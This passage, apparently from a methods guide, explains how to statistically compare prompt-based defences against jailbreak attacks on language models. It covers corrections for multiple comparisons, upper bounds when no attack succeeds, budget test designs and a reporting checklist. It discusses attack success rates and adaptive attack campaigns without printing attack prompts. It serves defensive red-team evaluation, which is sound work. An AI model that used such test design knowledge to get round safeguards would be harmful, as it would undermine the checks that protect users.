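In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) shows that a simpler linear version reproduces Miller's paired and clustered results for two models and extends to any number of models. He also recommends correcting for multiple comparisons. Four defences make six pairs, which across three models and two modes gives 36 comparisons. At the 5% level, about two would look significant even if all the defences were equally good. The free Python library *evalci* (2026) covers paired tests, clustering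 and this correction.

The tester can check the whole analysis by splitting the ten wordings of one defence at random into two groups of five and comparing them as if they were different defences. Over many splits, about 5% of the comparisons should be significant. A much higher share would mean the analysis underestimates the uncertainty.

### When no attack succeeds

If no attack succeeds in n independent trials, the true rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is

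1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n. After 300 trials it is about 1%. Kaur calculates the same limit from the other direction: a model with a true harm rate of 1% would have less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure.

The worked design has only 150 harmful requests, so the bound for one wording is 2%. Ten wordings give 1,500 responses, but entering 1,500 in the formula would give 0.2%, which is too optimistic because the responses to each request are related. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of responses by

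1 + (m − 1)·ρ,

where m is the number of responses per request and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the 1,500 responses carry about as much information as 790 independent ones. This is only a rough guide, because the exact bound needs a whole number of truly independent trials. A safer option is to count requests. If none of the 150 produced a success with any wording, the tester can say that at most about 2% of similar requests would produce one under the same conditions.

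When a tester adapts each message to the previous reply, the whole campaign is one trial, so a hundred messages in it don't support a bound of 3%. Kaur also points out that a failed attack is informative only if it would probably have succeeded against a vulnerable model. Suppose a campaign succeeds 90% of the time on vulnerable models and 10% of the time on safe ones, where "safe" means that the risk is acceptable even if some attacks succeed. One failure then divides the odds that the model is vulnerable by nine. If the campaign instead succeeds 85% of the time on safe models, one failure divides those odds by only 1.5. The baseline without a defence provides part of this check, because an attack that fails there can't show that a defence works.

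Comparing two very strong defences is harder than setting a bound for one. Kaur estimates that a one-sided test needs about 3,700 prompts per condition to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the test would have about a 23% chance of detecting that fall. If two defences both stop every attack in a test of this size, they are tied, and the tester should choose between them on over-refusal, answer quality or cost.

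### A version for small budgets

A smaller test can keep the same structure with two defences, five wordings each, one model, both modes, and 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests. Testing the defences takes 2,000 responses, and the baselines add 600. Under the earlier assumptions, the standard error of the gap is 5.5 points, so the test can detect a difference of about 15 points.

Writing more wordings can reduce the standard error without extra model calls. The tester writes ten wordings of each defence and tests each request with five of them, using every wording equally often. Both reasoning modes use the same assignments. The standard error then falls to about 5.0 points.

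When money is short, researchers should cut models and defences first, because dropping them only narrows the claim. Dropping the harmless requests, the baseline with no added text or the extra wordings would make the result hard to interpret. Repeating identical calls is a poor use of money unless the claim involves repeated attempts. In Messing's MMLU test, using each prompt three times on the same question led to errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a design that spread the calls over more questions and prompts.

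Messing recommends a small pilot to find out where most of the variance comes from. In a defence test, this mainly means estimating σ, the spread between wordings. The raw spread in the pilot will be too large because it includes sampling error. If the true spread is 5 points, the measured ASRs of ten wordings tested on 50 harmful requests will have a spread of about 6.7 points. The tester needs to subtract the sampling variance before planning the main test.

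### Developers who need only their own prompt tested

A developer whose product will use only one wording does not need to test ten, as long as the claim is only about that product. The wording term then drops out of the calculation, and the standard error of the gap between two fixed texts on 150 harmful requests is about 4.2 points, compared with 8.2 if the texts represent two kinds of defence. NIST includes deployers in the main audience for its draft guidance on benchmark tests, and many of them will find it most useful to test the exact prompt, model and mode they use.

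The rest of the protocol still applies. The developer needs a baseline, harmless requests, a judge that has been checked, and a separate set of requests for choosing the prompt. They can keep their own wording constant but can't control how users word their requests, so the test requests still need to vary.

The result also applies only to the exact prompt tested. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points across wordings, two versions with the same meaning will typically differ by several points, and a small edit could undo part of the benefit. A published score for one wording is therefore a weak guide to how a developer's own version will perform. An average over many wordings is more useful for choosing which kind of defence to start from, and the developer can then test the exact text.

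### What to report

- The claim, including whether it concerns the average, worst or best-tuned wording, which requests it covers, and whether the tester recorded it in advance.
- The full text of every wording and neutral prompt, its position in the input, and how the tester produced it.
- The number of candidate wordings and test calls for each defence, and confirmation that tuning used separate requests.
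- The source and number of harmful and harmless requests, and how the tester matched them.
- The model version, provider, test dates, chat template, default system text, reasoning setting, temperature and token limit, with the share of unfinished responses in each mode.
- The number of attempts per goal, the rule for combining them, what the attacker knew, and whether the attacks could respond to the defence.
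- The judge and its instructions, whether it read the reasoning, and its error rates against human labels for each defence, mode and model.
- The number of successes and trials for every defence, mode and model, including the baselines, with the same figures for refusals of harmless requests.
- The spread between wordings, and confidence intervals that include it.
- The number of comparisons and any correction for them.
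- An exact upper bound wherever no attack succeeded, with a statement of what counted as one trial.
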